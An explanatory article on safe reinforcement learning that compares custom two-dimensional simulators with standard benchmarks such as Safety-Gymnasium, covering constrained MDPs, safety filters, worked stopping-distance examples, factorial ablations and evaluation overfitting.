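# Custom simulators and standard benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning: controlled ablations and external validity

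## What are custom simulators and standard benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning?

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to earn reward while keeping a separately measured cost within a limit. Most of the training happens in simulation, where collisions cause no physical harm, and researchers use two kinds of simulated environment. A custom simulator is one that researchers write for their own study, usually a small two-dimensional world with a robot, a goal and some obstacles. They can set its dynamics, hazards, sensors and noise. A standard benchmark is a published set of tasks with fixed rules that many groups use to compare their methods. A result from one kind of environment may not hold in the other or on a physical robot.

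### A robot in a room with hazards

A wheeled robot might have to cross a room to a marked spot while staying off several patches of floor. The agent is the program that controls the robot. At every time step, the agent receives sensor readings and outputs an action, such as a turn or a push forward. The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

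After each action, the environment returns two numbers, a reward and a cost. The reward measures progress on the task, which here is movement towards the marked spot. The cost measures unsafe behaviour, and here it is 1 for a step on a forbidden patch and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt at the task, running from a starting position to a time limit, after which the environment resets.

A designer could combine the two numbers by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues against this. Nobody can work out in advance which penalty produces a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to drive across the patches, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A limit on cost states the requirement directly. It also suits the way safety requirements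 tend to work, since reducing cost below some level brings no useful gain.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. For a single kind of cost, the version that Ray and colleagues used in their experiments is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

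Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode under $\pi$. The reward and cost at step $t$ are $r_t$ and $c_t$, and $T$ is the last step. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes, which differ because starting positions, layouts and often actions are partly random. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost per episode is at most the limit $d$.

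The constraint applies to an average, so an agent can satisfy it despite some bad episodes. With a limit of 25, nine episodes at zero cost and a tenth at 250 satisfy it exactly. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes stricter versions that constrain the probability that an episode's total cost stays within the bound, or that apply at every step, but most of the CMDP methods it reviews use cumulative cost. The objective also doesn't measure how much harm the agent does during training, so Ray and colleagues recommended separately reporting the average cost per step over the whole of training.

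Definitions also differ in whether they discount cost, which changes what a limit means. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, so that later steps count for less. With the value of 0.99 that they used in training, a robot that spent a quarter of its time on forbidden patches would have a discounted cost of about 25. Under the plain sum, a total of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps means 2.5 per cent of the time. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a newer benchmark, also define the problem with discounting but judge their trained policies by the plain sum over an episode, which is the quantity to look for in a results table.

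### Two ways to keep cost down

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used training algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty weight $\lambda$ and trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\theta)-d\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $J_r$ and $J_c$ for its average reward and cost per episode. While cost is above $d$ the weight rises, and when cost falls below $d$ the weight comes down again, so the algorithm searches for the penalty that a designer would otherwise have to guess.

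Tomilin and colleagues tested the adjustment on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A version of PPO that subtracted cost from reward kept within the limit on seven tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian kept within it on seven, eight and eight, but did not reach high rewards. Its cost also tends to swing above and below the limit during training, a known weakness of the method. Ji and colleagues found these swings more pronounced than in a rival method, and traced them partly to how fast $\lambda$ changes.

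A safety filter (or shield) checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. For example, if the policy proposes driving forward at full speed and the filter predicts that the robot will enter a forbidden area, the filter substitutes a turn or a stop.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) splits a filter into a monitor and an intervention mechanism. Some filters hand control to a backup policy. Others choose the permitted action nearest to the one the policy proposed. *FAITH* (2026) writes this rule as minimising $\|a-a_{\text{nom}}\|^2$ over all actions $a$ that pass the safety check, where $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the proposed action. The nearest permitted action may not be the best one for the task, and if no action passes the check, the rule selects nothing. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) treats shielding, predictive safety filters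 and control barrier functions (which limit how a system may approach unsafe states) as one family, so the same idea appears in the literature under several names.

A filter needs accurate predictions, and many filters compute them from a known model of how the robot moves. Researchers who write a custom simulator already have such a model, because they wrote the equations of motion. On a task someone else built, they may have to estimate or learn one.

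### Point Goal, a standard task

Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal resembles the room with forbidden patches. Its robot, Point, has one actuator for turning and another for driving forward or backward. Its accelerometer, velocimeter, gyroscope and magnetometer supply three values each. The robot has to reach a goal circle, and each time it does, the goal moves to a new random place while everything else stays where it is. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

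According to the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the reward at each step is $r_t=(D_{\text{last}}-D_{\text{now}})\beta$, which is how much closer the agent has moved to the goal since the previous step, multiplied by a constant. The agent gets a further bonus for reaching the goal.

Hazards are circular areas on the floor that the robot can drive through, but doing so incurs cost. Vases are small movable blocks. The task has three levels.

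| Level | Hazards | Vases | Area for placing robot and objects | Range-sensor values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 2 × 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 1, without cost | 3 × 3 | 48 |
| 2 | 10 | 10, with cost | 4 × 4 | 48 |

The area also grows from level 1 to level 2, so the hazards alone are a little sparser. Level 2 is more crowded with things to avoid because of its vases.

The robot senses its surroundings through a simulated range sensor, or lidar, with sixteen readings for each type of object and a range of 3. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, each lidar responds to only one class of object, so a vase never hides a hazard. The page describes these observations as local, but a robot in the middle of the area has every object within sensor range, even at level 2.

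The customary cost limit is 25 per episode. Safety Gym, the suite the task comes from, let users choose the limit. Ray and colleagues used 25 in all their constrained experiments, and both Ji and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues kept it. Safety Gym counted a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, so the limit allowed 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. This limit is a convention for comparing algorithms, and nobody derived it from an acceptable accident rate.

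The cost limit does bind, however. When Ji and colleagues trained plain PPO on level 1, it got a reward of 26.32 at a cost of 48.20, nearly twice the limit. Their PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to 37.62, still above the limit, and the reward to 12.46.

### From gridworlds to Safety-Gymnasium

Early work on safe reinforcement learning mostly used small two-dimensional worlds. In AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2017, an agent moved between squares on a grid. The agent could observe its reward, but not the performance function that scored whether it reached its objective safely. Only one of the grids tested safe exploration specifically.

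OpenAI's Safety Gym followed in 2019. It replaced grid squares with continuous motion in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and combined three robots and three tasks across 18 environments with constraints and nine without. The suite depended on a software link to MuJoCo that lost support after 2021. In 2023, Ji and colleagues rebuilt it as Safety-Gymnasium, adding more robots and tasks and a companion library of 16 algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in continuous control.

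### What separates the two kinds of environment

A standard benchmark task can be planar, just like a hand-written navigation world. In Point Goal, the robot moves on a plane among flat circles and has two controls. MuJoCo does compute forces and contacts in three dimensions, and the suite also includes legged robots for which height matters a great deal.

A more important difference is that the person who writes a custom simulator usually also invented the method under test, and may favour it without meaning to. For example, someone whose filter assumes round obstacles will find it natural to simulate round obstacles. The designers of Point Goal did not know about the method, so they did not choose the task's quirks to suit it.

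Custom simulators and standard benchmarks also differ in how much control they give over the task, though less than one might expect. Safety-Gymnasium's users can change the number of objects, their positions and even the cost formula, and Ji and colleagues estimate that building a customised environment takes about 100 lines of code. However, the registered task Point Goal, level 1, is the same for everyone. A researcher who alters it has made a new environment out of standard parts, and published scores for the original don't apply to it.

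A private simulator lacks those published scores. When Ji and colleagues compared their own PPO-Lagrangian with the implementation that OpenAI released alongside Safety Gym, theirs reached 1.50 times the cost limit on Point Goal level 1, while OpenAI's reached 0.77 times. Whether the algorithm met the limit on this task therefore depended on the implementation. If only one group used the task, probably nobody would notice such a discrepancy. Trustworthy scores take a lot of computing time, which is one reason to begin with something smaller.

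A custom simulator becomes a benchmark once its developers publish it and fix its rules, and other groups report results on it.

### Ablation and two kinds of validity

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a method to measure what that component contributes. Suppose a team trains its room-crossing robot with PPO-Lagrangian and a safety filter. To learn what the filter adds, the team trains the robot again without it, keeping the room, hazards, sensor noise and training time the same. It repeats both versions several times from different random starting points, or seeds, because two runs of the same method rarely give the same results. Then it compares the reward and cost of the two versions.

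Internal validity is the degree to which the researchers' change caused the difference they measured. If cost is lower with the filter, but the team spent a week tuning the filtered version and only an afternoon tuning the other, the tuning may explain the result. Tuning even one setting can have a very large effect. On a block-pushing robot task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a general PPO setting (the clip, which restricts how far a single update can move the policy) from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of three safe algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them from behind a fourth algorithm to ahead of it. A reader who saw only the first ranking would have attributed the fourth algorithm's lead to how it handles cost, even though changing the clip setting could reverse that lead.

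External validity is the degree to which a finding holds in settings other than the one tested. The finding, for instance that removing the filter raises cost, has to hold in the new setting, but the exact scores will differ because environments don't share a reward scale. Researchers who test external validity with a second simulator normally train new agents there, so they aren't testing how agents handle distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it later meets. A method can work well in every simulator where its agents train and still produce agents that fail when the floor becomes slippery.

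External validity can concern two kinds of setting to which a result might generalize, and each needs separate evidence. One is another simulator. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) tests a filter in a simulation of a Dubins car, a textbook model of a vehicle that steers on a plane, and in a Safety-Gymnasium environment. It reports fewer safety violations than with a filter whose switching threshold stays fixed. Testing in both makes it less likely that the result depends on some peculiarity of the simpler simulation.

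The other target is the physical world, and agreement between two simulators is weak evidence about it because both may leave out the same things. For example, the standard range sensor in Safety-Gymnasium identifies which objects are hazards and which are vases, while a real lidar returns only distances. Safety-Gymnasium also offers a sensor that works more like a real lidar, but its documentation warns that tasks become significantly harder with it. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their suite may transfer only to a limited extent to complex safety-critical applications, and they name transferring trained policies to physical robots as future work.

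## Why do researchers build two-dimensional simulators for ablation studies?

Researchers build small two-dimensional simulators because in an ablation they have to hold everything but one component constant, which is easiest when they wrote every equation themselves. These simulators are also simple enough that researchers can sometimes calculate the correct result before running anything. Agents train in them quickly, so researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times.

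### Building a minimal testbed

The simplest robot for this purpose is a point mass, an object with a position $p$ and a velocity $v$ but no size or heading. The agent's action is an acceleration $a$, which may not exceed a maximum $a_{\max}$. At each step of length $\Delta t$, the simulator updates the robot:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+v_t\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+a_{t-k}\,\Delta t$$

The simulator applies the command from $k$ steps ago, so $k$ sets the action delay. With steps of 0.02 s, for example, $k=10$ gives a delay of 0.2 s. The robot can't stop instantly because its acceleration is limited. An agent that drives fast towards a hazard can therefore reach a point where no permitted action avoids the hazard, so even this simple world is a real test of a safety method.

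Each hazard is a circle with centre $h_i$ and radius $r_i$, and a step has cost 1 whenever $\|p_t-h_i\|<r_i$ for some hazard $i$. The reward can be the same as in Point Goal. A few settings make the world harder.

| Setting | Easiest value | What raising it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise $\sigma$ | 0 | whether the method relies on exact positions |
| Action delay $k$ | 0 steps | whether the robot brakes early enough when commands take effect late |
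| Hazard speed | 0 | whether the method allows for where a hazard will be |

Sensor noise should affect only what the agent observes. The simulator has to compute the cost from the true position, because otherwise raising $\sigma$ would change the measurement of safety along with the task.

Several recent papers use such testbeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses one called Seeker, in which a massless robot with an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² looks for the shortest path to a goal. Each episode randomizes the positions of the start, the goal and three obstacles. At least one obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the robot must avoid an obstacle in every episode.

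In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) modelled the robot as a point mass with accelerations of up to 3 m/s² along each axis, a top speed of 1.5 m/s, time steps of 0.02 s and a small random disturbance to its motion. At top speed along one axis, the robot needs about 0.38 m to stop, nearly four times its radius of 0.1 m. A position close to an obstacle can therefore be safe at low speed but unsafe at full speed, and the simulated sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe accounts for the robot's speed towards each obstacle.

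The simulator in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) is a good example of producing faults on demand, although the paper is about predicting failures and its robot follows a hand-written navigation rule instead of a learned policy. The robot crosses a 20-metre square arena with eight circular obstacles under six configurations, including ordinary sensor noise, noise three times as large, a gradual drift in the controller's commands, and sensors that drop out with a probability of 30 per cent at each time step.

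### Changing one factor at a time

The argument for this approach predates modern reinforcement learning. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) distinguished competitive testing, which establishes which algorithm is faster, from "scientific testing", which uses controlled experiments to find out why. In a competition, each entry contains every clever technique its developers could think of, so it is usually impossible to tell which one made the difference.

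Hooker's example was the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether each variable in a set of logical formulas can be assigned true or false so that all the formulas are true. Many programs solve it by choosing a variable, trying both values and repeating this with the remaining variables. To test whether the rule for choosing the variable matters, Hooker recommended comparing programs that are identical except for that rule.

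Hooker and V. Vinay then asked why some rules do better. One explanation was that good rules lead to subproblems that probably have a solution, and another was that they simplify the subproblems as much as possible. Hooker and Vinay turned each explanation into a mathematical model that predicted how different rules would perform. Experiments refuted the first model's predictions and agreed with the second's. Their programs were slower than some in the literature because Hooker and Vinay had deliberately left out devices that would have obscured the effect of the rule.

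Hooker also advised experimenters to measure what their explanation predicts. Both models were about the size of the search, so the right measurement was the number of branches the program explored, rather than running time, which also depends on the computer and the programmer's skill. In safe reinforcement learning, a researcher might believe that a filter works by making the robot brake earlier. Measuring the distance at which the robot starts to brake tests that belief directly, while total cost also depends on where the policy steers the robot afterwards.

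Standard tasks often change several things at once. Level 2 of Point Goal, for instance, differs from level 1 in its hazards, vases and area. If an agent's cost is higher at level 2, a researcher can't tell from the comparison which of these changes caused the increase. In a custom simulator, the researcher can add two hazards and keep everything else the same.

Tuning is another reason to use a small simulator. Changing a single PPO setting reversed a ranking in the experiment by Tomilin and colleagues, and there is no obvious way to settle how much tuning is fair. Hooker's answer was to run each algorithm at many parameter settings and study their effect, instead of looking for the best ones. That takes many more runs, which a small simulator makes practical.

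### Stopping in time: a case with a known answer

Suppose the point mass is heading straight for a hazard at speed $v$ and brakes at its maximum rate $a$. It takes $v/a$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With $v=2$ m/s and $a=2$ m/s², it stops in 1 m.

The formula can also be used to check the simulator before any agent trains. The update rule above moves the robot at its old speed throughout each step, so the robot travels $v\Delta t/2$ farther than the formula predicts before stopping. It needs 1.1 m to stop with steps of 0.1 s, and 1.02 m with steps of 0.02 s. A larger discrepancy would mean the program has a mistake. The rest of this example ignores the 2 cm.

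With an action delay of 0.2 s, the robot travels another 0.4 m at 2 m/s after the command to brake, so it needs 1.4 m in all to stop. A safety filter that doesn't account for the delay will command braking 1 m from the hazard. The robot will then enter the hazard at about 1.3 m/s and stop 0.4 m inside.

Some filters include a safety margin and brake sooner. If the filter first brakes less than 1 m from the hazard, the robot can't stop in time even without a delay. At 1.4 m or more, it stops in time even with a delay. Between 1 and 1.4 m, it fails to stop in time only because of the delay.

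A two-dimensional simulator lets the researcher predict the result of an ablation. Suppose the researcher removes a component that compensates for delay. If the filter first brakes 1.2 m from the hazard, the robot should collide, coming to rest 0.2 m inside it. If the robot also collides when the filter first brakes at 1.6 m, either the code is wrong or something other than the delay is causing collisions.

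Varying the speed can separate explanations that fit equally well at a single speed. A robot with no delay but weaker brakes than the filter assumes, with a true maximum deceleration of about 1.43 m/s² instead of 2, would also need 1.4 m to stop from 2 m/s. Testing only at that speed would not distinguish weak brakes from delay, but the stopping distances differ at other speeds.

| Speed | Stopping distance the filter assumes | With a 0.2 s delay | With weak brakes |
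|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.45 m | 0.35 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.40 m | 1.40 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 2.85 m | 3.15 m |

A delay adds stopping distance in proportion to speed, while weak brakes add it in proportion to the square of speed. The table also shows that a fixed margin is a poor remedy, because 0.4 m is enough at 2 m/s but too small at 3 m/s, where the delay adds 0.6 m.

Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) analyse the same failure in more general systems in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*. They explain that a controller that ignores the delay checks whether the current state is safe, although its command will take effect in a later state. The remedy is to predict the state at the end of the delay, using the commands already sent, and check that state instead. For the point mass at constant speed $v$ and delay $\tau$, the predicted position is $p+v\tau$,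 and a filter that uses it brakes at 1.4 m.

The prediction has to use the right delay. A filter that assumes a delay of 0.15 s when the true value is 0.2 s brakes at 1.3 m, and the robot stops 0.1 m inside the hazard. Kiss and colleagues treat such errors as a disturbance and add a correction that is strongest near the boundary of the safe region.

*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) demonstrates the failure in a simulation of a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. A controller designed for zero delay steered the Segway clear of a moving obstacle, but with a 0.1 s delay the Segway hit it. Enlarging the obstacle in the controller's calculations could have prevented the collision, but the formal safety guarantee would no longer have held.

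A researcher could still measure the stopping distances of a robot in a physics engine, but friction and the details of the motors would affect them, so the researcher would have no simple formula for checking the measurements.

### Giving every variant the same random conditions

If the agent with the filter happens to get easier layouts than the agent without it, the filter will look better than it is. Simulators generate layouts using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. A researcher can therefore test both agents on the same 500 layouts, with the same sensor errors and hazard movements, and compare them layout by layout.

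The gain in precision can be large. Let $A$ and $B$ be the costs of two variants on a random layout. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Suppose each variant's cost has a standard deviation of 10. If the variants are tested on separate layouts, the covariance is zero and the difference in cost has a variance of 200. If they are tested on the same layouts and their costs have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 40, so the researcher needs a fifth as many episodes for the same precision.

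Using separate random number generators for the layouts, the sensor noise and the learning algorithm keeps the layouts the same for both variants. If a filter draws random numbers for its own calculations from the generator that also places the obstacles, it shifts the sequence, and the two variants face different layouts from the next episode onwards.

Shared conditions reduce random variation much less in training than in evaluation. Two variants can start from the same network and the same seed, but once their updates differ, they visit different places and learn from different data. Matching the layouts makes the evaluation of trained agents more precise, but the researcher still has to train each variant many times.

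Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suggest a design that keeps even the learning history the same. The experimenter freezes an algorithm partway through training, changes one part of it, runs it briefly and measures the effect, then restores the frozen version. They propose it for large environments where a laboratory can complete only a single run, but it would also work in a small simulator. The design measures only short-term effects, so it can't show whether a component changes the agent's final policy.

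### Many cheap training runs

A two-dimensional simulator's speed matters as much as its simplicity because ablation studies require many training runs. For example, testing four versions of a method with four delays, five levels of sensor noise and 20 seeds per combination would take 1,600 runs. One processor core would finish them in a little over two days at two minutes a run, but would need about 11 months at five hours a run. Faster simulators have narrowed this gap for standard tasks, but a point mass moving among circles will remain among the environments that need the least computation.

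Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) compared Sarsa(λ), which updates its value estimates as the agent acts, with CMA-ES, which searches directly for good policy parameters. Short run times let them search extensively over both problems and method settings. They found regions of the problem space where each method performed better, which is more useful to someone with a new problem than knowing which method won overall. They also learned how the best settings, such as initial weights or population size, depended on the problem.

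### Ablating two components that overlap

Safe reinforcement learning methods often combine components that prevent the same accidents. Suppose a researcher measures how often episodes end in a collision for a method that trains its policy under a cost constraint and also uses a safety filter. The following numbers are invented.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without cost constraint | 40% | 8% |
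| With cost constraint | 15% | 7% |

A common form of ablation starts from the full method and removes one component at a time. Here it would produce three of the four numbers: 7 per cent for the full method, 8 per cent without the constraint and 15 per cent without the filter. Removing the constraint raises the figure by only one percentage point, so a researcher might conclude that the constraint does almost nothing and drop it.

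The version with neither component changes that conclusion. Without the filter, adding the constraint reduces collisions from 40 per cent to 15 per cent. The constraint works well, but the filter prevents most of the same collisions. A remove-one ablation can't show this because it tests the constraint only with the filter in place.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The interaction here is 25 minus 1, or 24 points.

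The filter leaves only 8 points of collisions, so the constraint could not have removed 25, and it is fairer to compare proportions. The constraint removes 62.5 per cent of collisions on its own but only 12.5 per cent with the filter in place. If it had removed 62.5 per cent in both cases, the full method would have had a collision rate of 3 per cent instead of 7.

Adding one component at a time to the bare method would also be misleading. The constraint alone removes 25 points and the filter alone removes 32, for a total of 57, which is more than the original 40.

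Whether the constraint is worth keeping depends on how far the researcher trusts the filter. If the filter will always work as well as it did in the simulator, the constraint adds little safety. But a filter that does not allow for a delay brakes too late, and a policy that has learned to keep its distance may then prevent a collision. It would make sense to repeat all four versions with the delay switched on, and to record how often the filter intervenes, since the constraint may reduce interventions without changing the collision rate much.

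Detecting the one-point difference also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 test episodes per version, the standard error of the difference between 7 and 8 per cent is about 1.2 points, so the constraint's apparent contribution could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point takes about 22,000 episodes per version, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. Running this many episodes is practical in a two-dimensional simulator.

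Hooker recommended factorial designs, which test every combination of factors, partly because they can measure interactions. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so five components require training 32 combinations, compared with six for a remove-one ablation. A researcher who can't train all 32 can at least train all four combinations of any two components that seem likely to serve the same purpose.

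The same design works for operating conditions. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* includes six configurations, including normal operation, more sensor noise, controller drift, and drift together with more noise. Comparing these four can show whether noise and drift are worse in combination than their separate effects would suggest.

### Scientific testing in four rooms

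Jordan and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning needs more of what Hooker called scientific testing, because a benchmark score can show that an algorithm worked well but not why. Their example was exploration, the problem of getting an agent to try enough of its surroundings. An agent that has found a small reward nearby may never discover a larger one further away.

They chose a simple world so that they could attribute the results to the algorithms. It is a version of four rooms, a well-known grid in which an agent walks between connected rooms. A goal ten steps from the start gives a reward of 5, and one 17 steps from the start gives 10. At each step, the agent has a one-in-three chance of moving as if it had chosen one of the other three actions.

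All the agents learned with Sarsa(λ). Some also received a bonus for trying actions they had rarely tried:

$$\tilde r = r+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Others began their episodes in states that they had seldom visited, and a further group combined the two methods. For comparison, the authors included plain Sarsa(λ) and a version that started in a random state anywhere in the grid. They ran each algorithm 100 times.

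The question was whether exploration improves the policy everywhere or only in the states that the agent often visits. To answer it, they measured how far the learned policy was from the best one across all states:

$$\|v^{\pi}-v^{*}\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_s\bigl(v^{\pi}(s)-v^{*}(s)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $v^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the learned policy. The optimal value $v^{*}(s)$ is the highest expected return from $s$ among policies that, like the agents in the experiment, sometimes act at random. Researchers can calculate $v^{*}$ in a small grid with known rules, so it provides a known correct answer, as the stopping distance does for the point mass.

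The exploration methods improved the policy over larger parts of the grid, and restarting in rarely visited states improved it over the largest part. In this world, restarting in those states worked about as well as starting in random ones, which suggests that where episodes begin matters a great deal. However, none of the algorithms came close to the optimal values. The authors suspected that this was partly because they had kept the learning rate constant, and they left the question for another experiment.

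The return from the start state would have hidden much of this because it depends mainly on the states along the agent's usual route. Two agents can earn the same return even if one of them has not learned what to do in the other rooms. For a robot, that difference would matter as soon as something pushed it off its route.

In another experiment in the same world, the authors varied $\beta$ from 0 to 5. With a very small bonus, the agent became trapped at the nearby goal. With a bonus of 5, it practically ignored the goals until the bonus had worn off. Comparing returns at a single value of $\beta$ would have shown only whether the bonus worked at that value.

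In the other, they measured how much time agents spent in the far room. Agents with both restarts and the bonus spent more time there than agents with only the bonus, at both values of $\beta$ and regardless of the chance of a random move. They note that if they had compared only returns, the apparent winner might have depended on the choice of $\beta$.

None of these experiments involved a safety cost, but return alone can mislead about safety in the same way. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses a grid where it may slip into lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training, which its final reward alone would not have revealed. With a shield, it earned a high reward early and committed few violations.

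The four-rooms results apply only to agents that stored a separate value for every state and action. Most current methods instead use neural networks, which may fail to represent some states properly. Jordan and colleagues left networks out on purpose, so that a network's failings would not affect their assessment of an exploration method. A separate experiment is needed to find out whether the exploration methods behave the same way with networks.

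### Worlds that suit the method

The main objection to custom simulators is that researchers can design them to suit their own methods. In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described the general problem in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Evaluation overfitting occurs when an algorithm does well in a test but not in the range of conditions the test is meant to represent. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to it because designers usually have the simulator and can try as many versions of an algorithm as they like. In the extreme case, a designer could build the solution to a familiar task into the algorithm and beat every competitor that has to learn it.

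Tuning can have the same effect less visibly. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, imagine an algorithm for which the researcher tunes every policy parameter. Once tuning had found the best policy, the algorithm would appear to solve the task immediately. Ordinary tuning gives the algorithm less information, but still includes some about the task, such as how much exploration the task needs.

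Whiteson and colleagues were mainly concerned with designers who adapt an algorithm to an existing environment. Researchers who build their own simulator can also adapt the environment to the algorithm. Suppose they test their delay-compensation method at several delays and report only the result at 0.2 s, where its advantage is largest. Every number in the paper may be correct, but readers will overestimate how much the method helps. Whiteson and colleagues believe that such bias is usually unintentional.

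Hooker gives a reason not to reject tailored worlds altogether. In a controlled experiment, the test problems are "not only likely to be atypical but deliberately so", because this lets the experimenter isolate an effect. A world with a long delay can show whether delay compensation works, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the compensation would improve a typical robot. The objection to tailored worlds is therefore strongest when researchers use a world they designed to claim that their method is better in general.

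Authors can also make tailoring harder to do and easier to detect. For example, they can fix the simulator's settings before running the final comparison, and tune the methods on different layouts from the ones in the test. Fixing the settings in advance helps less if the authors have already experimented with the simulator for months, because they will know which settings favour their method.

Sweeping the settings is a stronger safeguard because it shows where the advantage begins and ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a more complex simulation with flat and uneven ground. It varies how many steps ahead a shield looks, from 1 to 50, under increasingly frequent disturbances. The shield made the agent more robust at every horizon, but looking 50 steps ahead could make the agent too cautious and reduced the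 success rate in some conditions. A horizon of 25 gave the most consistent results. An ablation that only switched the shield on and off would not have shown that looking further ahead can hurt performance.

A sweep should include conditions where the method is expected to perform poorly. For delay compensation, these include zero delay, where the component can't help and may do harm, and unpredictably varying delay, where the prediction is often wrong. If the method also assumes circular hazards, the sweep should include some long, thin ones. Publishing the simulator's code lets sceptical readers add their own conditions.

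Whiteson and colleagues proposed a more systematic version, in which the evaluator draws many environments at random from a stated distribution. They tested it on a method that adapts to the range of its sensor readings. They created the environments by adding random noise to three standard tasks and altering the sensor readings. They used 25 environments from each task to choose settings and 100 new ones for the test. The adaptive method clearly beat a version with fixed ranges wide enough for every environment, and roughly matched a version given the correct range each time.

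They acknowledged that they had designed the distribution to favour the adaptive method, because they wanted to demonstrate the procedure. Random sampling stops a designer from tailoring an algorithm to any single environment, but someone still has to choose the distribution. They also described a version that keeps the distribution secret from the designer. It needs a trusted third party to run the tests, which is feasible for a competition but hardly practical for an ordinary paper.

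These precautions cover only the settings that researchers thought to include. If their simulator doesn't model friction, varying its settings won't show that the method fails on a slippery floor.

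## What does a standard benchmark add, and what does a sound benchmark study cost?

A standard benchmark tests a method on tasks that the method's inventors did not write. It comes with baseline algorithms that other people maintain and published scores that researchers can reproduce and compare with their own. A sound benchmark study takes a lot of computation and work because researchers have to cover several tasks, tune every method fairly and repeat each training run many times. The outcome also depends on how they measure safety.

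### What shared tasks and scores provide

A task designed by someone else can violate an assumption that a researcher made without noticing. In a hand-written navigation world, safety usually means keeping away from certain places. In Spider Lift, one of the tasks in CRAX, a six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping two or more of its feet off the ground. A safety filter that calculates distances to hazards would not work on this task, because there are no hazard locations to measure from.

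Other standard tasks are planar like Point Goal, even those with camera input. The Doom-based benchmark paper *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) points out that Safety-Gymnasium's camera-based tasks are essentially two-dimensional because nothing in them moves vertically. The hazards stand still or follow fixed paths.

A standard benchmark's baselines are as useful as its tasks. Researchers who write their own versions of rival algorithms have little incentive to look for mistakes that make the rivals look weak. OmniSafe, an open-source library, provides versions that anyone can run on Safety-Gymnasium. According to its *On-Policy Algorithms* page, each algorithm comes with default settings, replication scripts, raw data and training logs. A researcher who runs PPO-Lagrangian with these settings and gets scores very different from OmniSafe's knows that something is wrong before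 testing anything new.

Tomilin and colleagues used a similar check on CRAX itself. They trained PPO-Lagrangian to make a four-legged robot walk without breaking a speed limit, using ten seeds in CRAX and ten in Safety-Gymnasium. In both, the reward settled near 3,000 and the cost oscillated around its limit of 25. Training plateaued after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. Some gap is unsurprising, because the two simulators calculate contacts differently and the two PPO implementations differ in their details.

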